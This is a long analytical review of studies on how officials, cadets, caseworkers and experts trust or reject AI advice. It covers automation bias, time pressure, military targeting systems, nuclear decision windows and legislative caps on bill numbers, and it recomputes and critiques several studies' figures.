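Officials can follow AI advice selectively without being prejudiced. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock AI system that recommended how to fence off the area around a crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

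Trusting advice more when one agrees with it is partly sensible. Suppose that an officer picks the better of two options 70% of the time, an AI system does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time (0.56/0.62). When they disagree, the AI is right 63% of the time (0.24/0.38).

The officer in this example should therefore trust the AI less when the two disagree, but still follow it. An officer who follows the AI only when its advice matches their own judgment will be right 70% of the time, the same as without it, because the advice never changes their decision.

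An AI's agreement is also weaker evidence if the official's prompt influenced the answer. In AlgorithmWatch's tests, including a politician's name in the prompt sometimes had this effect. If an aide tells a chatbot which minister a briefing is for and the chatbot supports the minister's view, the aide may have learned very little from its agreement.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. The countries included the United States, China, Russia and smaller powers such as Sweden. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the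 advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. They did so most often for a human analyst when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for an algorithm when the adviser was still in testing. People may expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than a partly trained person.

The study's main finding is that the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell as people's experience with AI increased. Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with an index from 0 to 1 that combined people's knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their use of it. The chance of switching was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% at its peak and 16% for those with the highest scores. They compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

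The fall at the top of the index is probably smaller than that. The study's coefficients give a 16% chance at an index score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86, the same curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI. The raw averages also rise and then fall, so the rise-and-fall pattern may well be real.

Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer is not necessarily an error. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be using advice better than someone who switches 16% of the time. To find out, researchers have to measure how often people switch after right advice and after wrong advice separately.

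### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues did this in a follow-up in May 2025, when 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, took the same aircraft test. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves.

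The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. A further 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's counted as algorithm aversion, meaning that the advice was right and the participant did not switch to it. The study also reports rates of automation bias, or following wrong advice, of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These are about twice as high because they exclude the trials in which the AI was right.

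| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials in which participants switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| The study's adjusted estimate for wrong-advice trials | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of their 516 AI-advised trials, or 3.9%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, or 258, so cadets followed wrong advice in 7.8% of the trials where they received it. The study's own estimate of that rate is 8.3%, which differs slightly because it adjusts for things such as age, sex and attitudes to AI. It also uses only 870 trials, probably because some participants did not answer every background question. The 8.3% is a better guide than the 3.9% to what cadets do when the AI is wrong.

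Even that figure includes people who had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not have switched to it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer for wrong advice about 10% of the time, and the public about 35%.

The public's 52% accuracy was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a sensible response from people who couldn't do the task. This is unlikely to fully explain the public's much worse result, because the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy in practice.

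### Did participants really reject so much good advice?

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. If the AI gave cadets correct advice in about 258 trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" would mean they rejected 89% of it. In most of these cases, the cadet had probably chosen the right answer before the advice arrived and kept it.

According to the study, the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer, but it includes too many trials for that. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials with advice for 236 cadets. The 516 trials analyzed must therefore include nearly all of these, whether or not the advice agreed with the first answer.

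Practice scores again allow a rough correction. If cadets were right at first in 77% of the 258 trials, they had nothing to change in about 199. That leaves around 30 real rejections of good advice, or 6% of all the cadets' trials. The same calculation for the public gives about 19%. These are only estimates, but they undermine the study's conclusion that cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

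The study's overall switching rates are also inconsistent. They are 14% for cadets and 23% for the public in the tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in the text, and the study doesn't explain the difference. Cadets switched about 40% less often than the public in both versions, so that finding seems reliable, but neither pair of figures should be quoted without the other.

The cadets were probably better than the public at resisting wrong advice, but it is much less certain that West Point's training was the reason. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many people had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. The cadets were also all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

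### Caseworkers with a chatbot

An algorithm that outputs the label "enemy" is very different from a chatbot that answers in full sentences. The closest test of chatbot advice in public services involved 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They are not officials, but they must apply the same complicated rules.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about eligibility. A control group answered alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had written these suggestions into the test in advance to control what share were right, from 53% to 100%.

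Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots (96 to 100% accurate) answered 76% of questions correctly. This was a large improvement, but they would have scored at least 20 percentage points higher by following every suggestion. Yet caseworkers followed wrong suggestions on questions that they could probably have answered correctly alone. The table covers the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

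| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It shows how often a chatbot has to be right before people do better with it than without it:

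break-even accuracy = (no suggestion − wrong suggestion) / (correct suggestion − wrong suggestion).

On hard questions, a chatbot that is right only 20% of the time still helps a little, because caseworkers knew so little to begin with. On easy questions, it has to be right more than about 81% of the time to help, because caseworkers already answered most of them correctly and wrong advice can mislead them. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the questions were easy. Still, it suggests that officials should rely on a chatbot least in the field they know best, which may also be where they are best able to check its answers.

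The caseworkers trusted poor chatbots too much and excellent ones too little because they could not tell them apart. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and the chatbot's quality made no significant difference to how often they agreed with it.

Participants could not look anything up during the test, and 37% failed an attention check. A caseworker with a policy manual and a real client might do better. But real users also have to write the prompt, and the answer they get may be harder to judge than a multiple-choice option.

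### Unemployment officials in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with officials who decide unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the official has to send them questions. The model suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the official could edit.

Eight Colorado officials worked on past claims for several weeks, using the model in alternate weeks. Six reviewers from the state's quality team and senior management then compared the questionnaires without knowing how the officials had produced them.

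All eight officials found the model useful and said it was important to edit its drafts. But it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could be due to chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. On complex claims, editing took up the time that the model's drafts had saved.

The results show no sign of harmful deference. A tool that suggests topics could easily cause omission errors, since an official might stop looking for others. If this had happened often, the reviewers should have preferred the questionnaires that officials wrote alone, but they did not. The model may even have reduced omissions for two officials. Both said it often helped them find topics they would have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the questionnaires they wrote with it.

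The trial's eight participants, who were volunteers or hand-picked staff, are too few to settle much, and they had no backlog to clear. They used a small model that could run on the agency's own system and was far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Still, the trial shows why satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge an AI adviser, since every official liked the tool even though it made no measurable difference on average.

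### Which error is more dangerous

International rules mostly treat over-reliance as the main danger. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. The OECD names automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants who use AI to design policy.

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as following bad advice. This mistake may get less attention because people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. When a minister follows a bad forecast, an inquiry can find it in the file, but the harm from ignoring a good forecast may look like bad luck.

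The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who only judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports that those who must decide strongly prefer human advice. The finding may also apply to officials, who have to decide whether to follow advice too, although making policy differs from buying a product.

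Whether officials lose more by trusting AI advice too much or too little depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. Too much trust is the larger problem with a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, but when the chatbot is right 98% of the time, most of the loss comes from people who overrule it. Since models have improved quickly, rejecting their advice probably does more harm than it used to.

Better AI may also make people check less. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers and its users catch 70% of them, so 60 get through. A better system makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000 answers, but its users check less carefully and catch only 20%, so eight get through. The users of the better system show more automation bias but still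 make far fewer errors. Those eight errors could still be serious, especially if every ministry uses the same model and makes the same ones.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc make a similar point about experience. The pilots and doctors whom researchers found deferring to automation had worked with reliable systems for years, while few of the Dutch participants had much experience with algorithms. Officials may defer more as they get used to AI. Most of the American policymakers and staff in Penta's survey already use it daily, so the Dutch results may be out of date.

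### Fluent answers and shared responsibility

Language models may also be harder to resist than older systems because of how they write. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make advice more credible. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluency and persuasiveness add to the risk of automation bias, and that over-reliance is harder to measure in conversations. An official can only accept or reject a teacher's score of 4, but might reject the recommendation in a chatbot's memo and still keep its list of options and its estimate of the costs.

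Explanations did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted the AI's recommendations, but Selten and colleagues cite another study in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong ones. A well-written explanation probably has more influence on someone who has no firm view of their own.

Accountability could push officials in either direction. An official who has to defend a decision in public has a reason to check the advice. But an algorithm can act as what researchers call a "moral buffer", which makes people feel less responsible because the system seems to be in charge.

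A recent American case shows how hard it is to tell whether officials trust AI advice or use it because it suits them. According to Tech Policy Press, people reviewing grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It flagged a study of how the plastics industry had influenced local policy, and a grant to a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". An official who cancelled the museum's grant because they believed ChatGPT's answer would be showing automation bias. One who already wanted to cut as many grants as possible would be showing selective adherence, or just using the chatbot as an excuse, though the paperwork could look the same in both cases.

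### What aircraft can show about policy advice

Unlike real policy decisions, the aircraft experiments have a right answer to every question, so researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice. They can also repeat the test ten times with each person.

Claims about an adviser can also affect how people respond to its advice. The cadets switched almost twice as often when told the adviser was "extensively tested" as when told it was still in testing, although the advice was wrong about half the time in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see this response as a sign of good judgment, and it was reasonable given what the cadets had been told. But it also means a supplier could increase officials' trust in a poor tool just by describing it well.

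Much policy advice has no single right answer. A minister who rejects a chatbot's recommendation for a sugar tax may accept every fact behind it but care more about the price of food than about the expected fall in tooth decay. It would make no sense to call this algorithm aversion. Experiments can test the factual parts of the advice, such as whether a sugar tax has reduced tooth decay elsewhere, but they can't settle which aim should come first.

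The aircraft tests also differ from office work in when people see the advice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and people don't like to change an answer they have just given. Officials often read the advice first, and AI summaries swayed shoppers more when shown before the reviews. The tests may therefore understate how much officials follow AI advice, aside from any effect of facing a deadline on a bill rather than a ten-second task.

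The tests with aircraft, teachers and police all gave people advice to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence about omission errors. An official who receives three options from a chatbot can reject all three but may never think of a fourth that it left out. A ministry could test this cheaply by planting a flaw in a draft bill and giving half of a group of lawyers an accurate AI list of risks that omits the flaw. If fewer of those lawyers find it than lawyers without the list, the list has made them worse at reviewing the bill.

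## What time pressure does to the use of AI advice

Suppose a minister's adviser has four hours to decide whether to recommend closing a border crossing during an outbreak. Reading an AI analysis of the case numbers takes ten minutes. Checking it against hospital reports and calling the health agency takes three hours. With only 30 minutes, the adviser could still read the analysis but would have to skip most of the checking, and so would probably rely on the analysis more. With only three minutes, the adviser may not open the analysis at all and may do whatever the office did last time.

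A shorter deadline can raise or lower reliance on AI advice. People who are short of time tend to drop checking first, because it takes longest and often only confirms the advice. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people who had a reliable aid searched medical X-rays less thoroughly when time was short.

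Relying more on AI advice under time pressure can also be sensible, because people's judgment gets worse when they rush, while a program stays as accurate as before.

### Experiments in which reliance rose

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

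The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|),

where "own" is the expert's first estimate and "final" is the one made with AI. If an expert first said 20% and the AI said 40%, a final answer of 20% scores 0, 30% scores 0.5 and 40% scores 1.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The effect is statistically significant (p = 0.017) but small. In the example, it would move the final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. The scale also counts any change of mind, even one away from the AI, so an expert who went from 20% to 10% would score 0.25. In a separate regression that accounts for direction, the AI's weight was also higher under time pressure (0.48, against 0.41 without it). But a hurried first estimate is a poorer record of what the expert thinks, which could explain some of that increase.

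The experts abandoned a correct judgment because of a wrong prediction equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. These mistakes were larger under time pressure (28 percentage points from the true value, compared with 19), but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Average distance from the true value | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
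|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| With AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

Experts who used AI under time pressure did better than experts who had more time but no AI. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since the AI round always came second.

A larger experiment found a bigger rise in reliance. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Only some participants saw on-screen timers. The table shows overreliance, which is how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best medicine.

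| | Accuracy, no timer | Accuracy, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice shown first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice shown after the person's own answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the advice came first, the timer raised overreliance by nearly half but barely reduced accuracy. People without AI were much less accurate under the timer, so the advice helped more, adding 0.23 to accuracy with the timer and 0.11 without it. An official who judged the tool by its average results would see no problem, even though people under the timer accepted most of its bad recommendations.

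In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) set the longest deadlines in these experiments, and the closest to office work. They gave 40 freelance programmers one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. They counted each programmer's steps from screen recordings and used a language model to estimate how many steps the job would have needed without AI. A programmer who took six steps instead of an estimated ten had an offloading score of 0.4.

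The average score was 0.451 when programmers had one hour and 0.308 when they had four (p = 0.018). Programmers with less time reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less. In general, those with higher scores understood their finished program less well, although some who used AI heavily to learn understood their program well.

The programming study is a weaker test of time pressure than it appears from its numbers. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as established that time pressure raises reliance on AI, and used the experiment to check whether their new score would detect the rise. The share of AI-written code that programmers kept also rose under pressure, from 5% to 15%, but the increase was not quite statistically significant.

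### Experiments with less clear results

Border officers compare travellers' faces with passport photos, sometimes under a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Hua and colleagues gave 129 members of the public a similar task. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds, said whether they showed the same person, and then learned what a facial recognition system had concluded. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

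Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs they saw for two seconds and 14.8% of those they saw for ten. At least part of this difference arose because their first answers were worse when they had less time, and so disagreed with the system more often. Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors they accepted, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out an effect. On those errors, seeing the system's answer cut accuracy by 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten.

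Time pressure can also make people worse at using advice without making them rely on it more overall. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI adviser that was right half the time. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Under the time limit, participants who also read a chatbot's explanation of the advice used good advice less often to correct their own mistakes, and gave up more correct answers after bad advice. Across all conditions combined, only the greater tendency to give up correct answers was clear. Threatening to deduct money for wrong answers had mixed effects, so raising the stakes is not a dependable way to make people more careful.

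Researchers often cite *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) in this debate, but they disagree about what it found. Participants looked for forbidden items in X-rays of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) cites it to support the view that people rely on automation more.

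Rieger and Manzey's main results are about performance, so they support neither reading very strongly. When the advice came before people inspected the image, time pressure worsened their performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, time pressure worsened performance only for people without the aid. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 83.7% under time pressure, mainly because people missed more items. Its participants were slightly less accurate with the aid than without it.

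Two military simulations bear more directly on whether time pressure changes how people use a system. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people planning missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, but did not significantly change their strategy. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

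### Why the results differ

Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view probably explains some of the disagreement. In the alien experiment, the timer raised overreliance most when the advice came first. People who have already formed a view, even a quick one, have something to compare the advice with. But order can't explain all of the disagreement, since the participants who matched faces also answered before seeing the advice and still changed their minds more often when hurried.

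Which part of the decision the deadline shortens also matters. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* that people were more likely to follow AI suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having more time to study the problem beforehand depended on the task. Hua and colleagues limited how long people saw the faces but not how long they took to answer. Participants therefore had plenty of time to consider the advice but could not check it against the faces, which had disappeared.

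Advice also takes time to use. A verdict of "same" or "different" takes a second to read, while a chatbot's argument for and against an export ban takes several minutes. A minister with five minutes may accept the verdict but skip the argument, or read only its first sentence. None of these experiments tested the kind of long written advice that officials get from chatbots, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to it.

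### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and track targets, combines data from many sources and uses AI to identify objects in images. Kahn and colleagues report that a 20-person team at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived in minutes. According to Kahn and colleagues, who cite news reporting, such systems are a key part of how the United States could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

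The speed at which information arrives doesn't show how long commanders spent on each decision. Suppose a commander has eight hours a day to review proposed strikes. With ten proposals, each gets 48 minutes. If a faster system produces 200, each gets less than two and a half minutes, even though nobody has shortened a deadline. The commander could instead keep the number at ten and use the faster system to check each target more thoroughly.

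Early reports said that Israeli operators in the war in Gaza had only seconds to review targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think that this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. If so, the main decision was how much risk of error to accept, and commanders had made it before any operator looked at a screen.

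Time pressure and AI may also affect how responsible people feel. Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators, who had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In morally difficult scenarios, such as those with civilians nearby, participants attacked 60% of the time. The study reports no effect of the time limit or AI advice on how often they attacked.

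Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice (69 versus 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and when they had only four seconds (71 versus 73), but they still felt largely responsible. The study doesn't report how often they followed the AI's advice. The West Point cadets resisted wrong advice fairly well in a short aircraft test, but it is much harder to stay careful when approving real strikes all day for weeks.

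### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from nearby Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion under extreme stress, because Aegis, the ship's combat system, had identified the plane correctly and the crew overruled it.

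The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing, while crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The crew had also picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

The crew may have failed to read the machine rather than distrusted it. They expected an attack, and the altitude that contradicted this was on a display that someone could have checked in seconds. An official who already believes that a bank is about to fail could make the same mistake by skimming an AI analysis for the worst figure and missing the one that shows the bank has enough cash.

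Time pressure doesn't always make people cling to their first view. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that pathologists followed an AI more closely when it agreed with their mistaken estimates, but this link appeared weaker under time pressure. The study was online and used a ten-second countdown, which is much less stressful than a naval battle.

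### Minutes for a nuclear decision

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. Detecting the launch, confirming it and reaching the president use up some of that time, so a president who wanted to respond before the missiles landed might have ten minutes or less to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide.

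AI could help by combining satellite and radar data faster, which might give the president a few more minutes or a clearer warning. It could also produce a convincing false alarm that nobody has time to check. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both went against what their systems showed, so always trusting or always overruling the system would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

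Official positions focus on keeping people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden of the United States and Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision but not the analysis that leads to it. A president could make the final choice alone and still depend on an AI system's judgment of whether an attack was under way. The 2022 commitment also covers informing the president. But a person who has 20 seconds to approve an AI warning may be able to do little more than pass it on.

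The short deadline is also partly a policy choice. The United States has submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so a president does not have to launch before the missiles land. Deciding in advance to wait would give a president far more time than any faster analysis could.

### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

If the deadline stays the same, faster analysis leaves more time for everything else:

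time to think = deadline − time for analysis.

Suppose a government has seven days to respond to a rival's troop movements and its analysts need five of them, which leaves its leaders two days to think. If AI cuts the analysis to one day, the leaders have six. But the rival can use AI too, and may now be ready to act within two days. The leaders would then have only one day to think, compared with two before AI. They gain time only if AI shortens the analysis by more than it shortens the deadline.

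Trading firms competed to react faster than one another, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives high-frequency trading as an example of a process too fast for any human to intervene. Kahn and colleagues see a similar pressure in war. The United States, China and Russia are trying out AI in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Officers who need to keep up may hand decisions to a system even if they know it makes mistakes.

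In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while the institutions that have to respond would speed up much less. At ten times the speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They also expect AI to help people make decisions, but warn that people will face some important choices before that help is good enough.

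The missile crisis also illustrates the opposite view, that faster analysis gives leaders time to think. An American spy plane photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts identified them the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th. That day, he and many of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, but on the 22nd he announced a naval blockade instead. If the analysts had taken a week, he might have had to choose within hours, with more of the missiles ready to fire.

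Fast analysis helped Kennedy because the Soviet Union didn't know he had discovered its missiles in Cuba, so he could deliberate in secret. It also helped because the time needed to make the missiles operational didn't depend on how quickly Americans could read photographs. Neither condition would hold in a crisis where both sides react to each other's moves within minutes.

There is little direct evidence on which of these happens when governments adopt AI, but experiments on individuals are suggestive. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review when they had no time limit. With a 30-second limit, they took about 20, so they hurried more than they needed to. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under a timer kept up much of their faster pace after the timer was gone. Officials who get used to quick answers from a chatbot may similarly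 fail to use the time it saves them.

In most domestic policy, no rival forces the government to decide quickly. When a tool sorts consultation responses in hours, the ministry can use the weeks it saves to read the unusual ones, or it can announce its decision sooner. Ministers who want quick results may well prefer to announce sooner. Even the 2002 Iraq estimate had its deadline set by a vote, and Congress and the administration could have changed the date.

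## Limits on how much material is put up for decision

If a government can't move a deadline, it can still reduce how much people have to read beforehand. A volume limit, which some proposals call a bandwidth limit, caps the number or length of the items that go to a decision-maker. Related rules slow down submissions or bar bills from combining unrelated subjects.

Reading time is roughly

items × pages per item × minutes per page.

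Suppose a committee has 40 bills of 25 pages each, or 1,000 pages in all. If a new rule halves the number of bills but sponsors double the length of each one, the committee still has 1,000 pages to read.

| What the rule caps | Effect on the reader's load | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Falls, unless the items get longer | People with many proposals, who must drop some |
| Length of each item | Falls, unless authors file more items or move text into annexes | Authors, who must condense, and readers who need the detail |
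| Rate of submission | The total may not change, but the peaks are lower | Senders who have to wait, including honest ones close to a deadline |
| Subjects in one item | The pages stay about the same, but readers can judge each subject separately | Sponsors who need a package deal to win votes |

Herbert Simon argued that most of the effort information requires falls on the recipient. The first two caps shift some of that effort to the sender, who usually knows best what can be cut.

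### Bills per member

A cap on the number of bills is easy to enforce because a clerk only has to count them. About a quarter of US state legislatures have one, according to *Thank you, Speaker Rivas and Pro Tem McGuire, for Lowering Bill Intro* (Micheli, 2024).

In December 2024, California lowered its cap on the bills each member may introduce in a two-year session to 35, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. Micheli (2025), in *Maximum Number of Bills in the California Legislature*, calculates that this reduces the ceiling for all 120 members from 5,600 bills to 4,200. Legislators had not come close to 5,600 in the past decade, so the old cap restrained only the members who introduced the most bills. Jefferson Public Radio (2024) reported that 19 of the 40 senators and 24 of the 80 Assembly members reached or passed their limit in the 2023–24 session.

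Micheli estimates that the new cap would have removed between 200 and 650 bills from each of the last five sessions. Members introduced 4,821 bills in 2023–24, so even the higher figure is about 13% of that total. The effect could be larger if the estimate compares past totals with the combined limit for all members, because a member who files ten bills can't give the unused 25 to a colleague. It could also be smaller, because members can ask for a waiver.

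Limiting the number of bills may not reduce how much legislators have to read. Alex Vassar, a spokesman for the California State Library, told CapRadio that members might put a similar volume of ideas into fewer, bigger bills (*California Legislature sets new limit for how many bills lawmakers can file*, 2024). Checking this would require counting pages as well as bills.

Colorado is much stricter. Each of its 100 legislators may introduce five bills in a regular session, but the limit has many exceptions. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Joint Rule 24* (2024), extra bills from certain committees don't count towards it. According to the Mountain States Policy Center, appropriations bills don't count either, and a Committee on Delayed Bills can let a member exceed the limit.

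Caps are also easy to loosen, because in almost every state that has one, the chambers set it in their own rules. California's Assembly allowed 30 bills per member in 1997 and 40 by 2002. The speaker cut the limit back to 30 that year, but it had risen to 50 by 2023. The California Globe reports that Hawaii, Michigan, New Jersey and Washington tried caps and later dropped them.

In 2021 California's legislative leaders set a limit later in the process. Each member could send only 12 bills to the other chamber, and 70 of the 80 Assembly members had introduced more than that, according to the California Globe. Members could therefore try out ideas and choose among them after hearing the reaction. The limit reduced the second chamber's workload, but not that of the lawyers who drafted the bills or the committees that read them first.

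The stage at which a limit applies matters even more now that AI can draft bills. The U.S. House Office of the Legislative Counsel prepares far more bills than members introduce, so a cap on introductions could leave its workload almost unchanged. A member allowed to introduce five bills could have a chatbot write twenty, send them all to the office for checking, and introduce the best five. A cap on drafting requests would reduce the workload of such an office more. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) has listed some chambers' limits on requests alongside their limits on introductions.

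### One subject per bill

If legislators respond to a cap on the number of bills by writing bigger ones, a single-subject rule can limit how much they put in each. Colorado's constitution limits most bills to one subject, which the title must state. Colorado LegiSource's *Can I ever introduce more than 5 bills?* explains that the title gives the public notice of what a bill contains. Under such a rule, a legislator who wants more money for rural schools shouldn't have to accept a tax break for casinos to get it, or discover the tax break only after the vote.

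The rule's effect depends on how broadly judges define a subject. "Public health" could cover hospital staffing, pesticides and gun storage, so a rule that allows subjects that broad stops very little. But if judges insist on narrow subjects, they may strike down a sensible law because its sponsor dealt with two halves of a problem together.

A single-subject rule on its own may also increase the number of bills, since sponsors have to split mixed packages. It probably works best with a cap on the number of bills, because each rule blocks the easiest way to get around the other. Neither rule limits length, so a single-subject bill can still run to 600 pages.

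### Page limits for environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the likely environmental effects of major projects, such as a power line across federal land, before approving them. Projects with significant effects need an environmental impact statement, but a shorter environmental assessment may be enough when the effects are smaller or uncertain.

Since 1978, federal rules have set a normal length of 150 pages for environmental impact statements, or 300 for complex projects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025). But the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) examined 656 final statements and found that only about 7% had 150 pages or fewer.

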